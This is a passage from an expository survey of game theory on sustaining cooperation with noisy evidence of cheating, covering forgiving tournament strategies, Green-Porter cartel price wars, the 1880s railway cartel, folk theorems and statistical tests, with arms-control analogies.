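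The entries to Axelrod's second tournament are a natural sample of opponents not adapted to noise, since the rules had not mentioned errors. Axelrod (1996), in *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*, describes a program that runs all 63 of them with an adjustable amount of noise. Knight and colleagues found that several lesser-known entries do well under noise. Otto Borufsen's program, which came second to tit-for-tat in their error-free reruns, breaks off alternating defections. It also checks every 25 moves how often the opponent has cooperated, and stops cooperating if the opponent looks random or mostly hostile. This check limits how long an opponent can exploit the program's forgiveness.

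Evolutionary simulations favour contrition, as Wu and Axelrod's finding would suggest. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 populations of constant defectors, let new rules appear at random, and set the error rate at 0.1%. With T raised to 5.5, contrite tit-for-tat or its close relatives took over in 79 populations. With T lowered to 3.5, they took over in 71, Pavlov and its relatives in 20, and a low-scoring rule that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the other nine. But these simulations included only implementation errors, which every player could see and attribute correctly, so they provide little evidence about games in which players misread signals.

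How much forgiveness works also depends on who plays whom. Gevers's *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* simulates players who move around a grid, play their neighbours and die if they run out of energy. Harsher conditions favoured more generous players, while contrite ones did best when errors or potential defectors were common. One of the generous rules comes from the philosopher Patrick Grim, whose most successful strategy on a grid forgave 60% of defections. With the standard payoffs, a constant defector would earn 3.4 against such a player, more than the reward for cooperating. Such generosity can still succeed on a grid because generous players end up next to each other. A state can't choose its rival, so the stricter limit of forgiving one third of defections is a better guide for it.

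### Later strategies

Boerlijst and colleagues also proposed Prudent Pavlov, a rule that recovers from both kinds of error and resists constant defectors better than Pavlov does. It behaves like Pavlov, except that after any defection it resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. With the standard payoffs it is stable whenever δ is above about 0.62, and a constant defector earns 2.33 against it, the same as against generous tit-for-tat. However, cooperation takes longer to resume after each accident. A loses 2 points and B loses 7, and at a 1% error rate the average payoff falls to about 2.91.

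In the same report, Boerlijst and colleagues also studied how far one player can control the other's score. They constructed strategies they called equalizers, which give the opponent the same long-run payoff however it plays. One example always cooperates after the rival cooperates, cooperates one time in three after being cheated, and cooperates two times in three after mutual defection. Every opponent averages exactly 3 against it. The opponent gains nothing by cheating but also has no reason to cooperate, so an equalizer is a weak foundation for an agreement.

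Equalizers belong to a larger family called zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described and named in 2012. These strategies fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores. Some are extortionate, meaning that their users always take a larger share of the gains above mutual defection than their opponents do. The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) reports a later finding that a selfish strategy of this kind fails over time in an evolving population. When two extortioners meet, both strategies can hold only if neither player gains anything, so each scores 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Extortion therefore does not solve the problem of noise between two rivals who can both use it.

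The programs that now outperform the simple rules in noisy tournaments use much more of the history of play. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to train strategies against more than 170 opponents. These strategies won the standard tournaments and, along with one human-designed strategy, led the noisy ones. In the 2005 competition, Au and Nau's program did best among the entries that did not work in teams. It builds a model of the opponent from earlier moves, treats a departure from the pattern as a probable accident, and revises the model only if the departures continue. The British soldiers judged the German salvo in much the same way. This method needs a long record of the rival's behaviour, which two states in the first year of an agreement don't have.

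## How long should a punishment last if nobody may have cheated?

The strategies in the previous section respond to a rival's moves, but members of a cartel often see only a market result that depends partly on luck. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modeled how such a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. The members agree on a sign of possible cheating and on a fixed period of punishment. When the sign appears, they carry out the punishment even though none of them has cheated.

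### The Green-Porter cartel

In each round, every firm secretly chooses how much to produce. All the firms then see the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand. A low price can mean that a firm produced too much or that demand was unusually low.

In an invented example, two firms face a price equal to 120 minus their combined output, plus or minus a random amount that averages zero, and production costs nothing. The firms earn most together if each sells 30 units. The price then averages 60, and each firm earns 1,800 on average. But if one firm keeps to 30, the other does best by selling 45. The average price drops to 45, and the cheat earns 2,025 while the loyal firm earns only 1,350. Without an agreement, each firm would sell 40, the best reply to a rival who sells 40, and earn 1,600.

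To prevent cheating, the firms use a trigger strategy. They choose a trigger price, say 45, and each sells 30 units as long as the price stays above it. When the price falls below 45, both switch to the competitive output of 40 for a fixed number of rounds. They then return to 30, regardless of prices during those rounds, until the price next falls below 45.

If the random part of the price has a standard deviation of about 9, the price falls below 45 in about 5% of rounds when both firms comply and in half of rounds when one cheats. The false-alarm rate α is therefore about 5%, and the detection rate q is 50%.

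### Punishing when everyone knows that nobody cheated

If the price war is long enough, no firm gains by cheating, so none does. Each firm can work this out about the other, so when the price drops below 45, both know that demand was weak and nobody cheated, but they start the price war anyway. Every alarm in the Green-Porter cartel is therefore false, whereas the analysts in the first section had some correct alarms because their rival sometimes cheated.

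The firms still have to punish a low price even when each is sure the other hasn't cheated, because that confidence depends on the punishment. If they agreed to ignore a low price whenever they were sure of each other's innocence, they would ignore every low price, and either firm could sell 45 units without consequence. Each would then have a reason to cheat, and neither could be sure of the other any longer.

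The punishment is credible in one sense, since neither firm gains by quitting the price war alone. But both would gain by quitting together. If they could meet after a bad month and agree to forget it, they would be tempted to do so every time, and the threat of a price war would no longer deter cheating. The model leaves out this possibility. Governments in a treaty usually have a standing channel for such talks, which helps them clear up misunderstandings but makes it harder to commit to an automatic penalty.

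Economists valued the model partly because it treated price wars as part of how a successful collusive agreement works. Earlier models predicted that a successful cartel would behave the same way in every round, so a price war looked like the collapse of the agreement.

### Working out the length

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how long the punishment must last. Both players see the same alarm, which goes off with probability α if both cooperated and q if one defected. After an alarm, both defect for L rounds and then cooperate again.

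Let v be the value of being in a cooperative phase, over and above what a player would get from permanent defection. In the current round, cooperation earns R − P more than defection, or 2 points. With probability 1 − α no alarm goes off, and the player starts the next round with v again. With probability α an alarm goes off. The player then earns only P for L rounds, which adds nothing to the value above permanent defection, and gets v back when they are over. From the start of the punishment, that return is worth δᴸv. Discounting the next round by δ gives

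v = (R − P) + δ[(1 − α)v + αδᴸv].

Collecting the terms in v on one side gives

v = (R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − α) − αδᴸ⁺¹).

An alarm replaces v with δᴸv in the next round, so seen from today it costs a player δ(1 − δᴸ)v. Cheating raises the chance of that loss from α to q, and it gains T − R immediately. It does not pay if

δ(q − α)(1 − δᴸ)v ≥ T − R.

With a discount factor of 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 50%, a player loses about 3.4 points from an alarm that triggers a two-round punishment. Cheating makes an alarm 45 percentage points more likely, so the expected loss from cheating is 1.5 points, less than the 2 points gained by cheating. With a three-round punishment, a player loses 4.8 points from an alarm and the expected loss from cheating is 2.1, just enough to deter it.

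The average payoff per round is P + (1 − δ)v. The table shows this payoff for several punishment lengths, along with the expected loss from cheating once, which must be at least 2.

| Punishment length (L) | Loss from cheating, α = 5% | Average payoff, α = 5% | Loss from cheating, α = 10% | Average payoff, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.91 | 0.7 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.3 | 2.69 |
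| 3 | 2.1 | 2.76 | 1.7 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.70 | 2.1 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.45 | 3.5 | 2.13 |
| For ever | 8.8 | 2.03 | 5.2 | 1.69 |

If punishments are too short, players would cheat and cooperation would fail, so they would not earn the payoffs calculated for those lengths. The shortest punishment that deters cheating is best, because only false alarms then trigger punishment and each extra round lowers the players' payoffs. With α at 5%, the best length is three rounds, which gives an average payoff of 2.76, compared with 2.03 if the first alarm ended cooperation for good. Players then cooperate for 20 rounds on average before each three-round punishment.

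Doubling the false-alarm rate to 10% lengthens the punishment to four rounds and lowers the average to 2.48. Punishment must last longer even though an alarm is now weaker evidence of cheating, because cheating raises the chance of an alarm by less. False alarms also interrupt cooperation more often, so a cheat has less to lose by putting it at risk. Above a false-alarm rate of about 22%, even permanent punishment no longer deters cheating at this discount factor and detection rate.

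Some loss is unavoidable with an alarm of this kind. If the punishment were exactly severe enough, with no rounding up to a whole number of rounds, the average payoff would be

R − α(T − R) / (q − α),

which is 2.78 with α at 5% and 2.50 with α at 10%. The discount factor does not appear in this formula, so greater patience would not help. What does help is evidence that points to a particular player, which is central to the folk theorem for noisy games in the next section.

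### Why the best punishments may be rare and harsh

In the table above, where the trigger was fixed, permanent punishment reduced players' payoffs by more than a quarter. But a cartel can also choose its trigger. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, looked for the most profitable combination of output, trigger price and punishment length. According to Pearce's 1992 account, excerpted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), Porter found that it is often best never to return to collusion after the trigger. This can work because a cartel that threatens permanent competition can set its trigger price so low that weak demand hardly ever pushes the price down that far.

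The suspicion score from the first section, now seen by both players, illustrates the effect. For each alarm threshold, the formulas above give the shortest punishment that deters cheating when δ is 0.95.

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate (α) | Detection rate (q) | Shortest sufficient punishment | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 3 rounds | 2.40 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50% | 3 rounds | 2.88 |
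| 3.0 | 0.13% | 16% | 9 rounds | 2.98 |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 7% | 31 rounds | 2.99 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3.5 cuts the chance of detecting cheating to about a seventh, but it makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer. An alarm is then far more likely under cheating than under compliance, so the players can rely on a severe penalty that they almost never impose. Above a threshold of about 3.6, detection is so unlikely that even permanent punishment does not deter cheating.

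Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, dropped Porter's restriction to trigger strategies with a fixed punishment period and looked for the best scheme in which all firms behave alike. They found that it needs only two levels of output and two sets of prices. The firms produce the low, collusive output until a price in the first set occurs. They then switch to the high output and use the second set to decide, after each new price, whether to continue with it or go back. After every round, the firms start either the best equilibrium or the worst one.

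The table shows the reason. If a cartel uses a milder penalty, it must apply it to more prices to keep cheating unprofitable. Those additional prices are weaker evidence of cheating than the ones it already punishes, so it punishes innocent firms more often for the same deterrence. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) extended the result to a wider class of games and showed that, under certain conditions, every efficient equilibrium must use only these extremes.

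The worst equilibrium can leave firms earning less than they would in ordinary competition. Firms that choose output can flood the market, as long as the prospect of higher profits later makes each of them take part. In the prisoner's dilemma, no equilibrium is worse than permanent mutual defection, because a player can always secure at least 1 point a round by defecting.

Porter also found that the cartel should produce more than the output that maximizes joint profit. Its best output does not fall as demand becomes noisier or as the number of firms grows, and with very many firms it reaches the competitive level. In the two-firm example, suppose each firm sells 33 units instead of 30. The price averages 54 and each firm earns 1,782, only 1% less than before, but the most a cheat can gain falls from 225 to about 110. With less to gain from cheating, the cartel can punish less. Rivals negotiating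 an arms limit could similarly allow each side somewhat more weapons than would be ideal, provided that this makes secret building less attractive.

The case for rare and harsh punishment assumes, among other things, that extreme readings are strong evidence of cheating. If an instrument fault sets off the alarm in 1% of rounds whatever the players do, a threshold of 3.5 requires 57 rounds of punishment and yields 2.69, while a threshold of 2 still requires three rounds and yields 2.84. The case also assumes that the players know how likely extreme readings are. Without such faults, a threshold of 3.5 produces a false alarm about once in 4,300 rounds, so two states could never check that figure from their own experience.

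The model also assumes that the players respond to incentives. At a threshold of 3.5, 93% of violations go unpunished, which does no harm if nobody cheats. But if a rival prefers an arms race and cheats anyway, the loyal player would receive S for 14 rounds on average before the first alarm. By then it may have fallen too far behind to punish, which is Fearon's objection. A government unsure of its rival therefore has reason to set a lower threshold and use shorter punishments than the optimum. A later section covers penalties that grow with the evidence.

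Abreu and colleagues considered only schemes that treat all firms alike. In *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Demougin and Fishman let each firm sell a different product at its own price and let firms pay each other. Under a technical assumption that they consider reasonable, a suitable system of payments then gives the cartel the full joint profit despite the noise.

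### The railway cartel of 1880–86

The best-known test of the theory uses the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways that carried grain, flour and provisions from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated openly because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, until 1890. The committee set an official rate and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. Its weekly figures survive for the 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886.

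Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether the railways had switched between collusion and price wars. The trade press had reported in which weeks the members kept to the agreement, but Porter did not think these reports very reliable, so he inferred the switches from rates and tonnage. He jointly estimated how much grain shippers sent by rail at a given rate and what rate the railways charged given their costs, allowing the margin above cost to be high in some weeks and low in others. The Great Lakes helped him separate the two relations, because ships took business from the railways when the lakes were free of ice but did not change the railways' costs. Porter rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and cost alone explained the movements in rates.

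Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, repeated Porter's analysis and compared it with an 1893 Senate report that recorded when the committee's rate departed from the recommended one. The cartel was in good order for 203 weeks according to the trade press, 246 according to Porter's method and 251 according to the Senate data. Depending on the measure and the method of estimation, the official rate was 41% to 99% higher in stable weeks, other things being equal. Cooperation thus broke down and recovered several times, as Green and Porter's model requires, whereas permanent punishment would have prevented any recovery.

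Repeated breakdowns also fit other theories, so it matters what set them off. In the Green-Porter model, a price war follows an unexpected fall in demand. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner proposed instead that collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is high and firms expect it to fall, because cheating is then very profitable and the business that a later price war would destroy is worth less. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, adapted both theories to the railway data and found "some support" for the Green-Porter theory.

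According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison built several measures of suspicious behaviour from each railway's traffic, such as a share well above its recent average or its allotment. None of these measures did much to predict a price war, but random shocks to total demand did. If cheating had started the wars, one railway's share should usually have jumped first. The result therefore fits a cartel that punished its members after unlucky demand shocks, when nobody had cheated.

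It is also somewhat awkward for the theory, because the committee allotted shares and had figures on each railway's traffic, so a cartel using the best available evidence should have reacted to an unusual share. Ellison also examined whether members secretly cut prices, which the model rules out in equilibrium.

Mariuzzo and Walsh agree that surprises started the price wars but measure them differently, as errors in the grain market's forecasts of New York prices. In their account, a war starts when grain in New York turns out more expensive than expected and the railways have missed a chance to ship more and charge more, whereas in Green and Porter's model the trigger is a price so low that it looks like cheating. Mariuzzo and Walsh's finding supports the idea that outside shocks disrupt cartels more clearly than it supports Green and Porter's trigger.

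Other researchers point to causes that have little to do with monitoring. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* found that the approaching spring opening of the lakes helped explain cuts in the official rate, along with unexpected demand shocks and the entry of new firms. A cut before the lakes open may be a sensible response to competition from ships. Entry fits the timing of the breakdowns. The Chicago and Atlantic railway joined the market in mid-1883. By Porter's measure, as Mariuzzo and Walsh recalculated it, the cartel was stable in 82% of weeks from 1880 to 1883 but only 57% in 1884 and 1885. A new member wants a share of the traffic, and the old members may fight over whose share to cut without suspecting anyone of cheating.

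*The JEC Revisited* (2009) suggests that debt weakened the cartel. The railways owed large sums, while the members of the express-delivery cartel of the same period were all creditors and had no breakdowns. A firm that may go bankrupt before it earns later profits effectively has a low discount factor, so the threat of a future price war deters it less. But the two cartels differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish whether debt was the cause.

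The railway record is good evidence that rivals can return to cooperation after a period of open conflict, and moderate evidence that shocks nobody caused can start such a conflict. It does not show that the railways had chosen a trigger and a punishment length in advance.

### Cartels that shared data

Price wars are expensive, and many cartels have tried to avoid them by getting better evidence of cheating. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners, using detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The institute made its members' business practices uniform so that price cuts would be easier to see, but it did not fix prices or output. At the meetings, the refiners worked out whether anyone had cheated and explained their own actions in advance so that others would not mistake them for cheating.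 The refiners evidently thought suspected cheating worth investigating, whereas firms in the Green-Porter model never investigate because they already know that nobody cheated.

Later cartels pooled their sales figures. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes the cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive. Its members negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers and could not observe each other's prices, so they monitored sales against agreed quotas. At a meeting in 1994, an executive of Archer Daniels Midland told the others that if his company got its 67,000 tons, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." The citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports.

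Harrington and Skrzypacz showed that a price war is a poor punishment in such a market. Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either one's share of sales exceeds 70%. A firm that cuts its price slightly becomes more likely to exceed 70%, and its rival becomes less likely to. If total demand does not respond to price, the two effects cancel exactly and the chance of a price war stays the same, so q equals α in the formula above. The threat therefore does not deter small price cuts, however patient the firms are. In the Green-Porter market, by contrast, extra output by any firm pushes the price down and makes an alarm more likely.

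Even when a price cut shows up clearly in sales, whether firms can collude depends on the number of customers. In a second example, every customer goes to the cheaper firm, or picks one at random if prices are equal, and the firms start a permanent price war once one of them wins all the business. With two firms and two customers, one firm gets both orders by chance half the time when prices are equal, and the firms cannot sustain collusion however patient they are. With five customers, this false alarm happens only 6% of the time, and reasonably patient firms can collude.

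Harrington and Skrzypacz propose compensation as the remedy. Each firm pays the others a set amount for every unit it sells, so a firm that exceeds its quota pays on balance and one that falls short receives money. This makes cheating unattractive even though nobody can prove it. A firm that sells too much by luck also pays, but the money goes to the other members instead of being lost in a price war. The firms fall back on permanent competition only if one of them refuses to pay, which everyone can see. The citric acid and sodium gluconate cartels did something similar by having members buy from each other.

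Compensation works only if the reported sales figures are accurate. Harrington and Skrzypacz leave open why firms would report truthfully, though they note that the lysine producers acted as if the numbers were accurate. Rivals also need something to compensate each other with. Firms can transfer money or goods, but two states that suspect each other of secret weapons work have fewer obvious options. They can still choose punishments that hurt the side that appears to have broken the agreement and benefit the other.

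## When can noisy evidence still support full cooperation?

In repeated games generally, patient players can come close to full cooperation if the evidence distinguishes one player's cheating from another's. The price-war cartel loses some profit however patient its members are, because a low price is equally strong evidence against both firms and the only penalty hurts both. Harrington and Skrzypacz's compensation scheme avoids this loss because sales figures show which firm sold too much.

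### Evidence that points to one side

Suppose A and B each have an alarm that both can see. A's alarm goes off in 5% of rounds when A cooperates and in 50% when A defects, regardless of what B does. B's alarm works the same way. Whenever a player's alarm goes off, that player gives the other 4.44 points. Defecting gains 2 points but makes this transfer 45 percentage points more likely, an average loss of 2 points (0.45 × 4.44), so a player gains nothing by defecting. When both cooperate, false alarms still trigger transfers, but each player receives as much as it gives on average. Each therefore earns 3 points a round, as if there were no noise, whereas a single shared alarm of the same quality allowed at most 2.78.

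In a similar example from Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), a player pays what it owes because refusing would end cooperation for good. With these numbers, that threat is strong enough if δ is at least 0.69.

Weak evidence can also support full cooperation. If cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 10%, the payment must be 40 points and δ must be slightly above 0.95, but each player still earns 3. A shared alarm that weak could not support any cooperation.

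*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proved that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, including full cooperation. The main condition is that no deviation by one player produces the same pattern of public signals as a deviation by another. A yes-or-no alarm fails this condition because, even if it reacts more strongly to A's cheating than to B's, A can cheat only some of the time and produce the same alarm rate as B's cheating. If each player has two moves, the signal needs at least three possible readings, such as "nothing unusual", "points to A" and "points to B".

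The theorem does not require money. Players can shift future advantages instead, for example by having A cooperate while B defects. With the standard payoffs, this wastes one point per round, because the two players together earn 5 points instead of 6. But false alarms hit both sides and mostly cancel. Over 1,000 rounds, each player has about 50 false alarms, and the two counts typically differ by about eight. Players who keep a running account and settle only the difference waste far less than players who act on all 100 alarms, and the longer they can wait to settle, the smaller the waste per round. Two states might settle such an account with extra inspections of the side with the worse record.

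Compensation gives B a motive to set off A's alarm. The example rules this out by assumption, but a state that benefits from an accusation may be tempted to fabricate evidence for it.

### Paying for today's promise with tomorrow's payoffs

The 1994 theorem builds on a method that Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti published in 1990. They wrote the players' average payoffs as a weighted sum of today's payoffs, with weight 1 − δ, and the average payoffs promised from tomorrow on, with weight δ. The promised payoffs can depend on today's signal, and they must vary enough with it that nobody gains by cheating today.

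A set of payoffs is self-generating if the players can support every payoff in it using only promises of future payoffs from the same set. They can then support tomorrow's promised payoffs in the same way, and so on, so every payoff in the set is an equilibrium payoff. Wolitzky notes that the set must be bounded, because otherwise players could back each promise with a larger one the next day and never deliver.

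With one shared alarm and δ at 0.95, the two payoffs 2.78 and 1 form such a set. The players cover 1 by defecting today and promising 1 again. They cover 2.78 by cooperating today and promising 2.78 again, except that after an alarm they hold a public lottery with a 13% chance of permanent defection. Today's 3 points and an average promise of 2.766 give

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 2.766 = 2.78.

Whenever the alarm goes off, each player loses an average of 4.44 points from the lottery. This equals the payment in the first example, but here nobody receives the points. If δ rises to 0.99, a 2.5% chance of permanent defection is enough, but the loss from permanent defection is about five times as large, so the average loss per alarm is still 4.44 points. More patience therefore does not raise the payoff above 2.78.

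The players cannot avoid the loss by having A pay B whenever the shared alarm goes off. This would give A a reason to cooperate, but B could gain 2 points by cheating and would also receive A's payment more often.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* describes how the lysine cartel dealt with noisy evidence of cheating. Its members at first agreed only on a target price. When prices stayed low, the European producers blamed Archer Daniels Midland, whose executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The company was in fact overproducing, but the others could not prove it from the price alone. The members then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that had sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little.

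### When each side sees something different

With a shared alarm, both players also know when to start a punishment. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses a two-round example to show that this isn't true when readings are private. A and B watch each other with their own instruments. Each instrument gives a bad reading 5% of the time when the other side complied, and the errors are independent. Both plan to cooperate in the first round, then continue the relationship after a good reading and end it after a bad one. In the second round, each earns 3 if both continue, 1 if both end it and 0 if they choose differently.

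Suppose that A gets a bad reading. If B is following the plan, B cooperated, so A concludes that its own reading is wrong. A also knows that B's instrument gave a good reading with 95% probability, in which case B will continue. A expects 2.85 from continuing and only 0.05 from ending the relationship, so it ignores the bad reading. B can predict this, so it can cheat in the first round without being punished. The plan therefore fails for any error rate above zero, even though it would work with perfect instruments.

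In the Green-Porter cartel, firms also know that an alarm is false, but each starts the price war because it expects the other to. Private readings can support the same expectation if they are closely correlated. For example, two states that record the same earthquake on their own seismometers can each be fairly sure what the other has seen. According to Wolitzky, George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed that many strategies designed for shared signals still work in this case if players react only to recent signals.

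Proof of cheating does not coordinate a response if only one side has it. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok 2005) studies two firms that each see their own noisy price. The noise is bounded, so a price outside a certain range proves to a firm that its rival cheated, but the rival does not know what the firm saw. The firm with the proof floods the market in the next round to show that it caught the violation, and both then compete permanently. If the noise is small enough, the firms cooperate fully at the same discount factors as under perfect monitoring. They never punish by mistake, because an honest firm cannot produce a price outside the range. An intelligence photograph of a banned missile might be such proof, but most evidence of secret weapons work is weaker.

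### Reports and indifference

Players with private readings can also tell each other what they saw. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima showed that public reports can restore cooperation. But a player may lie if an accusation brings it a payment.

A third player can remove the motive to misreport. If B reports a bad reading on A, A transfers 4.44 points to C. The report doesn't change B's payoff, so B has no reason to invent or conceal one. With only two players, A's points have to go to an outsider or be discarded. If α is 5% and q is 50%, each player in the two-player case loses 0.22 points a round to false alarms and earns 2.78, so in this simple scheme honest reports between two rivals can do no better than the shared alarm.

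Verified records support cooperation better than unverified reports. *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication* (Mouraviev, 2006) models firms that can meet to show each other output figures that cannot be forged, but the antitrust authority may discover the meeting and fine them. Mouraviev finds that meetings can be profitable for moderately patient firms. Very patient firms can deter cheating without them, and a very impatient firm would cheat so openly that records would add nothing. The choline chloride cartel met every six months to compare sales and verified the figures through a trade association. Joint bodies that examine treaty evidence, discussed in a later section, do similar work for governments.

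In 2002 Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki constructed strategies that need no reports, because a player following them does not have to guess what its rival saw. Suppose again that α is 5%, q is 50% and δ is 0.95, but that each player sees only its own alarm. Each player is either friendly and cooperates, or hostile and defects. A friendly player turns hostile with 35% probability after an alarm, and a hostile player turns friendly with 18% probability after a round without one. Whether the rival cooperates or defects, it averages 2.78 against a friendly player and 2.11 against a hostile one. It therefore gains nothing by departing from the strategy, and if both players start friendly, each averages 2.78.

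Like the equalizers of Boerlijst and colleagues, these strategies give the rival no positive reason to cooperate. Wolitzky adds that players using them respond to readings they know to be uninformative, and that a slight change in the players' preferences might determine their choices instead. Because governments' preferences shift with elections and budgets, a government would find it hard to keep a rival exactly indifferent.

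### Why a slower reaction can work better

Players get better evidence if they collect signals over many rounds before deciding whether to punish. With the shared alarm, ten rounds of compliance produce an average of 0.5 alarms, while ten rounds of cheating produce an average of 5. Roy Radner studied this approach, called a review strategy, in 1985.

It is harder to deter a player who cheats in only one round of the review. Suppose the players don't learn which alarms went off until the end of the review, and punish only if the alarm went off in every round. In a two-round review, the chance of a false punishment is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), and cheating once raises the chance of punishment to 2.5%. The penalty must be about 89 points to deter that, but players suffer it so rarely that the loss per round is half as large as before. The table shows the best average payoff and the discount factor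 at which permanent defection becomes a large enough threat.

| Rounds per review | Chance of a false punishment per review | Discount factor needed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.98 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.999 | 2.93 |

This works only if nobody sees the results early. A player who learned that the first round had passed without an alarm would know that no punishment could follow, and so could cheat freely in the second. In 1991 Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce separated the effect of early information from the effect of patience. They found that releasing information sooner, or letting players change their moves more often, can reduce cooperation between patient players.

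Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in the study that describes the lysine cartel, reach a stronger result. In their model, two firms see a price that depends on total output and moves continuously with random noise. If the firms can adjust output quickly enough, they cannot collude at all, even with side payments. Over a long period, they could tell from the price whether they were both colluding, but at each moment they must decide whether to start a price war based on the latest evidence, which is weak. They start so many wars by mistake that the lost profits cancel the gains from collusion.

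Agreeing to wait doesn't work either, because after seeing the first prices, a firm would cut output to avoid a price war or raise it if a war looked unlikely. Each firm also expects the other to help prevent a war, so both overproduce from the start. Collusion is most profitable when firms can change their output moderately often.

It also matters whether the evidence is bad news or good news. If cheating makes a rare alarm ten times as frequent, patient players can still average about 2.78 however short the rounds are, because they have to respond only when an alarm goes off. But if the rare event is good news, such as a successful check of a site, a day without it is normal whether or not the rival is cheating. With very short rounds, players who always punish together cannot use such evidence to sustain cooperation.

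Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, put patience and evidence into one limit that holds for public and private monitoring. The average gain from cheating that the players can deter is at most

√[δ / (1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

If cheating raises the chance of a yes-or-no alarm from α to q, detectability is (q − α)² / [α(1 − α)]. It is 4.3 if the chance rises from 5% to 50%, but only 0.05 if it rises from 5% to 10%. For the same variance, deterring the same gain with the weaker alarm requires δ / (1 − δ) to be about 80 times as large. Halving the length of a round roughly doubles δ / (1 − δ), but with continuous noise it also halves detectability, so this limit does not rise when players react faster.

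Laboratory evidence on reaction speed is mixed. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012), 96 subjects played a market game in pairs and could change output every one, two or three periods. In theory they could collude only at the middle speed, but the results support this only weakly. Overall cooperation rates were 25%, 25% and 21%, which did not differ significantly. Subjects who could react fastest cooperated most at first but less with experience. In the last two of seven games, cooperation was highest at the middle speed, though not significantly higher than at the fastest.

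### Testing a record before punishing

Players who pool evidence still need a rule for when the record justifies punishment. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) takes that rule from statistics. In its model, the players agree to act at random in fixed proportions, and everyone sees the actions but not the proportions each player actually uses. Suppose two states agree to patrol a strait on half of all days, chosen at random so that smugglers cannot predict them. A state can save money by patrolling less often than it promised, and a single day without a patrol does not prove that it has done so.

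The sequential test keeps a running score for each state, starting at 1. Each day it estimates the probability of that day's action from the state's earlier record, divides this by the agreed probability, and multiplies the score by the result. A state that patrols on 15 of the first 30 days has a score of 0.2, one that patrols on 10 has 1.2, and one that patrols on 6 has 58. If a state keeps its promise, its score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. If both states punish forever once either score reaches 40, the chance that punishment ever starts while both are complying is at most 5%, however long the agreement lasts. In a Green-Porter cartel, by contrast, a false price war is certain to happen eventually.

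This test also limits the expected time to catch a cheat, but only if the cheat departs from the agreement in the same way throughout. A state can build up a good record first and then exploit it. A state that skipped every patrol from the first day would reach a score of 40 on the ninth, but one that had patrolled on 50 of the first 100 days could then skip 41 in a row before its score reached 40. The threat of punishment may therefore not deter a state with a good record, so the strategy is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, which would have to hold up after any history.

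The batch test divides time into blocks and judges each one separately, so a state cannot use past compliance to offset later cheating. The test handles any pattern of cheating and is approximately subgame-perfect after all but a small fraction of histories. But it does not limit the total probability of false punishment. Suppose two states judge blocks of 30 days and punish forever if either patrols on six days or fewer. A compliant state has a 0.07% chance of failing each block, but the chance that two compliant states fall into permanent punishment is 13% over 100 blocks and approaches 100% as the number of blocks grows.

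A cheat could also patrol on exactly seven days in every block. Longer blocks would let the states set a stricter limit without more false alarms, but would also let a cheat skip patrols for longer before anyone checked. Capitaine and colleagues accept some undetected cheating in both versions, as long as the gain from it is small.

Both versions also assume that the players see each other's actions correctly, which is nearly true for a patrol boat in a strait but not for a hidden laboratory. Before two states could test a record of ambiguous alarms in the same way, they would have to agree on how often the alarms go off when nobody is cheating.

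## What do people do in experiments with noisy signals?

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter sets the rate of false alarms and tells the players what it is, so they don't have to agree on it. Researchers can then vary only the noise, or only who sees the signals, and measure the effect on cooperation. In most of these experiments, people are slower to punish when signals are noisy, and many keep cooperating. A sizeable minority defects almost regardless of the conditions.

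### Waiting for a second defection

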